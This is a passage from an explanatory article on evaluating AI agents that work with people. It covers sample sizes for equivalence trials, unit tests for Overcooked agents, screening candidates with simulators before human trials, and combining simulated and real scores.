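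With 40 people and the same standard deviation of 50, the interval extends about 13 points on either side of the measured difference, so even a measured difference of zero would not establish equivalence. With 196 people it extends about 6 points, so a measured difference of 2 would give an interval from −4 to 8 and pass the test. For an 80% chance of passing when the agents are equal, the trial needs about 214 people.

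Each pair of agents then has one of three results: one agent is better by a meaningful amount, the two are equivalent, or the trial is inconclusive. A pair still counts as equivalent if the difference is statistically significant but smaller than the margin. Reversing a pair counts as a simulator error only when people clearly did better with one of the agents.

### Testing chosen situations

An average score can hide a rare but serious failure, both in human trials and in simulation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) therefore borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check specific difficult cases. They put Overcooked agents in situations where the right action was clear, such as when the counters held an unusual number of objects, when the agent was blocking a partner who insisted on delivering a soup, or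 when the partner had stopped playing. They scored each agent by the share of attempts in which it did the right thing within a time limit.

They compared these scores with the agents' average reward when paired with 20 simulated partners, half of them models trained to imitate people and half planning programs. Some agents had started their training games from situations recorded in human play. This generally improved their unit-test scores, but their average reward stayed the same or fell, depending on their training partners. A developer looking only at the average would have seen no reason to use the method.

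None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the tests. The researchers' hand-designed planning program scored 86% on unusual situations and 95% on difficult partners, so high scores were possible. More recent agents may do better.

Knott and colleagues turned to unit tests partly because their preliminary games with people were too noisy to be useful without a huge sample. They did not check whether agents that pass more tests are better or more popular partners, so the tests are best used separately from the ranking, to exclude agents with unacceptable failures before a human trial. The tests also cover only situations where the right action is clear, which leaves out many real disagreements about how to divide the work.

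### Simulators for the shortlist, people for the final choice

Human trials cost too much to run on every agent, so a practical compromise is to test all of them in simulation and only the best few with people. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) similarly recommends using simulated customers for early assessments of shopping assistants while keeping real people in the evaluation.

The main risk is that the simulator eliminates the agent people would have chosen. Suppose there are 12 candidates. Three are close rivals of the best agent, and the simulator has a 40% chance of ranking each of them above it. The other eight are clearly worse, and the chance for each is 5%. The human trial has 196 people, who spend 20 minutes with each finalist.

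| Finalists | Chance of losing the best agent | Hours of play with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | None |
| 2 | 51% | 131 |
| 3 | 19% | 196 |
| 4 | 4% | 261 |
| All 12 | 0% | 784 |

Testing only four finalists with people takes a third as much work as testing every agent, and it rarely leaves out the best one. However, this calculation assumes that the simulator's mistakes about different rivals are independent. If the simulator cannot handle the best agent's style of play, it may rank many rivals above that agent, and a slightly longer shortlist won't help. The loss is usually small if a close rival wins instead, but it can be large if the simulator ranks an agent too low when that agent performs far better with people than the others do.

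Viola estimated how much screening would reduce the number of real trials in eight published validations of robot simulators, requiring a 95% probability that the chosen policy was within five percentage points of the best. The reduction was between 21% and 100% in seven of them, and zero in the eighth. These estimates assume that the published success rates are exact, which is optimistic because most came from few trials.

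The number of candidates a developer can test for real may also change which training method is best. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) reanalysed results from a simulated hopping robot. Behaviour cloning gave the best expected result when a developer could try up to four trained policies, picked at random. When the developer could try more, CQL, a reinforcement learning method, did better. They also found that picking candidates at random could compete with more elaborate selection methods when the developer could try only a few, so a developer should check that a simulator's shortlist beats a random one.

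Simulated results can still be useful once the human trial starts. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated runs with a smaller number of real ones. In its simplest form, the method estimates an agent's real score as

simulated average over many situations + average of (real − simulated) over the situations tested both ways.

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. If real and simulated scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.7 across situations, this estimate needs about 40% fewer real trials than one that uses real scores alone. If the correlation is below 0.5, this simple version is worse than using real scores alone.

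The human trial should include at least one agent picked at random from those the simulator rejected. If people play only with agents the simulator selected, nobody will find out if it is rejecting good partners. One rejected agent per trial gives little information, but combining the results of successive trials gives an estimate of how often this happens.
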